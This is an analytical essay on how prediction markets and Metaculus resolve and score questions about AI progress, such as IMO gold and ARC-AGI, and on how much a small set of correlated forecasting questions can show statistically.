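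A yes resolution is possible. RedNote said it would make its model open source "in the near future", but that release would come too late for the Grand Challenge, whose draft rules require a release before the first day of the contest. The AIMO Prize is the more likely route because it is still active, with more than 4,000 teams taking part in its competition this year, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026).

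If somebody disputes a result on Polymarket, holders of the UMA token may have to vote on what the wording means. The price of an ambiguous contract therefore partly reflects how traders expect those holders to vote. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes a growing user backlash against these decisions.

### A cost limit on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Manifold's question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* listed several deadlines, starting with 1 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3, with a score above 85%, less than two weeks before that date.

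The question still resolved no for the first deadline. The rule limited running costs to roughly $10,000, and a commenter pointed out that o3's run had cost far more. The creator had also warned that it was unclear how to treat private models without a known price, such as o3 at the time, but the run was apparently so far over the limit that this uncertainty hardly mattered.

Many readers would care about the cost limit. An employer deciding whether to pay for such a system would find the market's "no" more useful, but someone who wants to know whether AI can solve the puzzles at all should count o3's result as a yes. Traders expected the difference to be temporary. After that ruling, they put the chance of a yes by the next deadline, 1 January 2026, at 82%, according to a stored copy of the market.

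A forecaster who had given the first deadline a 10% chance would score 0.01 under the market's rule and 0.81 without the cost limit.

### A model the public could use

Manifold's question *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no on 29 July 2025. The private models from Google and OpenAI clearly didn't count, so the argument was about older, public models.

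It arose because two researchers had just reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced gold-level solutions when they had it check and improve its own proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, the published version by Huang and Yang, extends the method to Grok-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August, so its results couldn't have been used to settle this market.

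One trader asked whether the result counted, and whether the market should wait for more attempts like it. The creator refused, saying the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many solutions. The answers were public by then, and people who know a solution can unintentionally steer a model towards it. The creator preferred MathArena, a separate test of public models, in which none came close to gold.

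A strict reading of the question could arguably have led to a yes. It asked whether members of the public would be able to produce gold-level solutions with an AI model "once the problems are posted online", and Huang and Yang seem to have done so. But the creator had explained in advance that the aim was to keep information about the contest from reaching the model, which supports a no. The creator also admitted that it might have been clearer to ask whether the solutions would be generated on 16 and 17 July.

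The more important difference is whether the people who prepare the model could already have seen the answers. Hints alone can't distinguish the cases, because Willison notes that Google had also given its winning model general advice on Olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions to other problems.

### Scoring the same forecast both ways

Suppose a forecast of p resolves no under the written rule but would have resolved yes under a broader reading. The difference between its two Brier scores is:

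(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p

For a forecast of 50% the difference is zero, and it grows as the forecast becomes more confident. These are some of the 2025 Olympiad prices, scored under both readings:

| Forecast | Probability of yes | Award from a named organisation (no) | Gold-level score by any AI (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, spring 2025 | 30% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Constant 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
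| Manifold, spring 2025 | 69% | 0.476 | 0.096 |
| Polymarket, last trades | 0.1% | 0.000 | 0.998 |

The table counts Kalshi's contract as a no because its rule was nearly the same as Polymarket's. The 30% forecast has a log score of −0.36 under the narrow reading and −1.20 under the broad one.

The order of the forecasts reverses completely. Polymarket's traders were forecasting the ruling, and they did so almost perfectly. The second column of scores doesn't show that they knew little about AI, since the gold-level results were public by the time of the last trades.

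A few such cases can noticeably change an average. Metaculus's sample of yes-or-no AI questions had 64 questions. In a set of that size, if a broader reading changed three resolutions from no to yes, and the forecast for each had been 10%, the mean Brier score would get worse by 3 × 0.8 / 64, or about 0.04. That is nearly the whole gap between the Community Prediction's 0.207 and the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

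Even the broad reading measures mathematical ability imperfectly. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends only on how well the human contestants do. Both models that reached gold in 2025 scored exactly the minimum. If the students had done well enough to raise the threshold by a point, the same proofs would have earned silver, and the 30% forecast would have scored 0.09 under either reading.

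### Should a scorer follow the rule or the headline?

The organisers of the Grand Challenge faced this choice within hours of Google's announcement. In the forum thread *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), one participant suggested relaxing the requirements for Lean and open source, arguing that the point of Lean was independent verification and the Olympiad's graders had already checked Google's proofs. Thaman objected that nobody can waive agreed criteria afterwards. Buzzard also refused, saying the challenge had always been meant to promote open-source methods and proof-checking software.

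I find Thaman's argument convincing for scoring forecasters. People who read the conditions and based their forecasts on them would lose if an administrator later decided to go by the headline instead. And if traders expected administrators to depart from the rules, they would have to predict the administrator's decision as well as the event.

But most readers never see the conditions. After the 2026 Olympiad, someone who saw only the title of Polymarket's contract and a price of 15% would have thought AI was unlikely to reach gold that year, when it had just achieved full marks. Resolved questions can also mislead. An analyst who takes "no" on the 2025 contract to mean that AI fell short might count a high forecast as too optimistic, even though AI had the capability.

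The difference between the rule and the event may also be part of why crowds tend to expect too many events. The small print usually makes a yes harder to reach, so traders who base their price on the headline will tend to pay too much for a yes. The 2026 contract looks like an example. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the bias comes from this.

One remedy is to put the condition in the title. Metaculus did this in a question about an "open-source AI", and a reader who quotes that title is unlikely to think the question covers Google's private model. A clear title doesn't guarantee a careful forecast, though. Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* named the prize in its title and stated that the model had to be publicly shared. On about 22 July 2025, just after two private models had reached gold, its 21 traders still gave a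 52% chance that the prize would be won before 2026. An award would have settled Polymarket's contract as yes, so the contract's 0.1-cent price implies that the prize wasn't awarded, and the forecast scores 0.27.

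## How much can a few related questions show?

The 64 yes-or-no AI questions that Metaculus scored in 2023 may hold only as much information as about 21 unrelated ones. If so, the crowd's score of 0.207 is about one standard error better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and luck could easily produce a gap that small. The estimate of 21 depends on assumed numbers, because nobody seems to have measured how closely the scores on AI questions are related. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions can take far less data.

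### The sampling error of a Brier score

A different set of AI questions would have given the same crowd a different Brier score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test of language models as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set, and the same idea works for forecasts. If the questions are unrelated, the typical error of the mean score is its standard error:

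Standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions. Metaculus didn't publish s for its AI questions, so the calculations below assume 0.2, which is realistic. If a calibrated crowd says 30% on every question, it scores 0.09 on most of them and 0.49 on the rest, so s is 0.18. If it says 20% every time, s is 0.24.

With 64 unrelated questions, the standard error is 0.2 / 8 = 0.025. The 95% interval around 0.207 runs from 0.158 to 0.256, so it just includes 0.25. The score is 1.7 standard errors below 0.25, and a crowd whose long-run average was 0.25 would do at least this well about 4% of the time.

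### One release, many answers

Questions about AI are usually related. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model had the best score on nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. If a platform had asked, for each benchmark, whether anyone would beat the record by the end of that month, one announcement would have settled all nineteen questions.

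Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is nearly as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for pairs from the same category (0.79). *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79% of the variation in frontier models' scores, but the share is about half in Epoch AI's larger collection of benchmarks.

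None of these figures can be used as the correlation between forecasting scores, because forecasters may have expected most of the general improvement, and only the unexpected part makes them wrong on many questions at once. Part of the correlation in these figures also comes from comparing models released years apart, since a much newer model beats an old one on almost anything.

Related outcomes don't guarantee positively correlated Brier scores. Suppose a crowd gives 30% to each of two events, and the same release will make both happen or neither. The two scores are always equal, so their correlation is 1. Now suppose one benchmark result decides two questions, one about a lower threshold and one about a higher threshold, and the crowd correctly gives them 70% and 30%. A result above both thresholds scores 0.09 on the lower one and 0.49 on the higher one, a result below both scores the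 reverse, and a result between them scores 0.09 on each. The correlation between these scores is −0.43.

### Effective sample size

If n questions fall into equal groups of m, and the scores of any two questions in the same group have correlation r, then:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The denominator is called the design effect. Medical researchers use it to plan trials that assign whole groups of people, such as all the patients of one practice, to the same treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, 2015) explain that people in the same group tend to respond alike, so each additional person from that group adds less information than someone from another group would.

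If the 64 questions form eight groups of eight and r is 0.3, for example, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, and the effective sample size is 64 / 3.1, or about 20.6. The standard error rises from 0.025 to 0.2 / √20.6, or about 0.044. The score of 0.207 is then about one standard error below 0.25, and a crowd with a long-run average of 0.25 would do at least this well about 16% of the time.

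Other assumptions give quite different answers. Each cell shows the effective sample size of 64 questions, with the standard error in brackets:

| Questions per group | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 (0.029) | 34 (0.034) | 23 (0.042) |
| 8 | 38 (0.033) | 21 (0.044) | 12 (0.057) |
| 16 | 26 (0.040) | 12 (0.059) | 6 (0.079) |

The right cell is hard to guess because the effect of grouping can differ greatly between tests. Miller calculated standard errors for language-model tests with and without an allowance for grouping. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the allowance made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the allowance increased the standard error by only 10%.

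Asking more questions about the same events soon stops helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives a limit for people's ratings of AI answers. A group of ratings is never worth more than 1/r independent ratings, however many it contains. Applied to forecasting questions with r at 0.3, the limit is 3.3 independent questions per group, or 27 for eight groups. A platform that had opened hundreds more questions about the same eight releases would have gained the equivalent of at most six independent questions.

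Groups of unequal size reduce the effective number further, so Rutterford and colleagues warn against using only the average size. In Polymarket's Tech category, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count an average of 4.24 markets per event. If r is 0.3, using that average gives an effective number of about 2,180 for the 4,308 markets. But at least half of the events have only one market, which lowers the effective number to at most about 1,590. The assumed r could be too high here, because scores on rival outcomes can be negatively related.

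### Metaculus's simulation

Metaculus simulated how a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored on its 64 questions. The simulation drew many sets of outcomes, assuming that each question resolved yes with a probability equal to its average Community Prediction, independently of the others. The simulated crowd scored worse than the real score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score was a little worse than a calibrated crowd should expect, but bad luck could easily explain it.

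Assuming the questions are independent makes the simulated scores vary too little. With the design effect of 3.1, the scores would spread about 1.8 times as widely, and a calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 roughly a third of the time. In the "near chance" dispute, allowing for related questions therefore makes it harder to show either that the crowd was badly calibrated or that it beat a constant 50%.

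The evidence from the 88 continuous questions is stronger. Metaculus repeatedly resampled those questions, and the crowd did no better than an even spread of probability in less than 0.1% of the samples. The same design effect would raise that figure to 4% at most, so luck would still be an unlikely explanation for the crowd's better score.

### Dillon's count of yes answers

Dillon tested whether the crowd expected too many AI developments by counting how many of his 41 binary questions resolved yes. The crowd's median probabilities added up to 17.48 expected developments, but 11 happened.

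If the questions are independent, the total follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads from flipping coins with different biases. Its variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the questions. Dillon's average for p(1 − p) was 0.2032, so the variance is about 8.3 and the standard deviation 2.9. Eleven is 2.2 standard deviations below the expected total, and Dillon put the probability of 11 or fewer at 2.48%.

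He then replaced the median on each question with the lower quartile, the probability below which a quarter of the forecasts fell. That gives 13.65 expected developments and a 25% chance of 11 or fewer, so the outcome is quite compatible with the more sceptical forecasts. But this doesn't make the median, which Metaculus shows its visitors, any more accurate.

Dillon warned that progress in AI would affect many questions together, so the true probabilities are probably higher than the calculated ones. If the outcomes came in groups of about eight with a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would be 5.1 instead of 2.9, and the chance of 11 or fewer under the median forecasts would be about 12%. On its own, this result is weak evidence that the crowd leaned towards yes, although Manifold's much larger samples show the same lean.

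### How many questions would be enough?

The number of independent questions needed to detect a difference d in the mean Brier score is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A scorer needs about 780 questions to tell whether a crowd is better than a fixed score by 0.02 when the spread is 0.2. If the questions come in groups of eight with r at 0.3, the scorer needs about 2,400, spread over some 300 separate events. Comparing two topics takes twice as many questions on each topic, because both averages have sampling error.

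Rearranging the formula gives the smallest difference a sample can reliably detect, 2.8 standard errors. For 64 questions, that is 0.07 if they are independent and 0.12 if they are grouped as in the illustration. The gap between Metaculus's AI questions and its questions on all topics was 0.08, which is more than three standard errors if the questions are independent but about 1.8 if they are grouped. Metaculus users probably found AI harder to forecast than other topics, but the evidence is weaker than 64 independent questions would provide.

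Sampling error is much smaller for Manifold's 4,215 AI markets, with a standard error of about 0.003, or 0.005 with the same grouping. The main doubt about their scores is the look-ahead flaw, which a larger sample would not reduce.

### Resampling by event or release

A scorer who has the individual scores doesn't need to assume a value for r. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with sets of paraphrases of the same question. For AI forecasts, the procedure would be:

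1. Assign each question to the event or model release that would settle it, without looking at the scores.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some groups will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the mean score over all the questions drawn.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

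In an invented example, eight releases each settle eight questions. The releases' mean scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 and 0.41, and the overall mean is 0.21. The standard error calculated from these eight means is 0.043, close to the illustration's 0.044, and calculating it requires no guess about r. Leaving out the release with the worst forecasts would improve the overall mean to 0.18, and leaving out the one with the best would worsen it to 0.23.

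Eight groups are still very few. Rutterford and colleagues advise using the t-distribution instead of the normal distribution when there are so few groups, which widens the example's 95% interval from 0.12–0.29 to about 0.11–0.31. Simple resampling would make the interval too narrow.

The hardest step is choosing how to group the questions. A question that resolves no because nothing was released can't be grouped by release, so grouping by the quarter in which questions are due to resolve may be more practical. Platforms' own groupings are convenient, but they may put two markets on the same model into different events.

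Grouping related questions can change the score as well as its uncertainty. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that duplicating an event increases its share of a forecaster's total, and suggests giving each block of related events equal weight. On Polymarket, weighting events equally turned the average loss on longshots into a gain. The scorer should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results.

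No way of grouping the questions helps if one hidden event affects the whole sample. Suppose 20 questions each ask about a development that depends on whether a new training method works, and the method has a 50% chance of working. Each development has a 90% chance of happening if it works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes the method will work and says 90% on every question. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if the method works and 0.73 if it fails. The average, 0.41, is far worse than the honest forecaster's score, but the gambler still has about a 50% chance of doing much better than the honest forecaster.

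Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts that depend on a presidential election, and quote the winner of a 2022 contest who had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new resolution dates. AI forecasts made in early 2024, for example, shared the uncertainty about whether reasoning models would succeed. Another hundred questions from the same month would have shared it too, but forecasts made in 2026 would not.

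### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Two forecasters who answer identical questions face the same easy and hard cases, so much of the luck cancels when one subtracts their scores question by question. If their scores have spreads s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the spread of the differences is:

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × c × s₁ × s₂)

The comparison of Metaculus and Manifold on 64 shared questions shows how much it can help to score both platforms on the same questions. Metaculus was ahead by 0.023, and *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* reports that it was also ahead in all 100,000 resampled sets of questions. The p-value from the paired test implies a gap of about 4.1 standard errors, so the differences between the platforms' scores on each question had a spread of only about 0.045. At that spread, about 40 independent questions would be enough to detect a difference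 of 0.02, compared with 780 at a spread of 0.2. If the platforms had been scored on two unrelated sets of 64 questions, each with a spread of 0.2, the standard error would have been 0.035, which is larger than the gap itself.

Related questions are still a problem after pairing. Many of the 64 questions were about the war in Ukraine, and a design effect of 3.1 would reduce the gap from 4.1 standard errors to 2.3. The scorer should therefore resample the differences by group as well.

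It also helps less when the two forecasters often disagree. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who knew every true probability, and others whose forecasts contained random errors. With 100 unrelated questions, a paired test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

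Metaculus's tournament for AI forecasters in late 2024, which covered many topics, had the same problem. Metaculus gave related questions less weight and compared the best AI system with a team of professionals on a weighted total of 96 questions. The professionals were ahead by 8.9 points on a scale based on the log score, but the 95% interval ran from 18.8 points ahead to 1 point behind. A gap of 8.9 points is roughly the difference between a forecaster who correctly says 50% every time and one who says 30% or 70% at random, which would give Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.29.

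On the 64 AI questions, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.025 better than the Community Prediction. Both aggregates covered the same questions, so a paired test is possible, but Metaculus didn't publish one. The gap would exceed two standard errors only if the questions were independent and the score differences on each question had a standard deviation below 0.1. The standard deviation could be above or below that. For example, moving a forecast from 70% to 80% improves the score by 0.05 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't. If the event has an 80% chance, the standard deviation is about 0.08.

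Comparing forecasts on the same AI questions can also show whether a crowd is more accurate than a trend line or another platform. This method can't test whether crowds are less accurate on AI than on politics, because the two topics have no questions in common.
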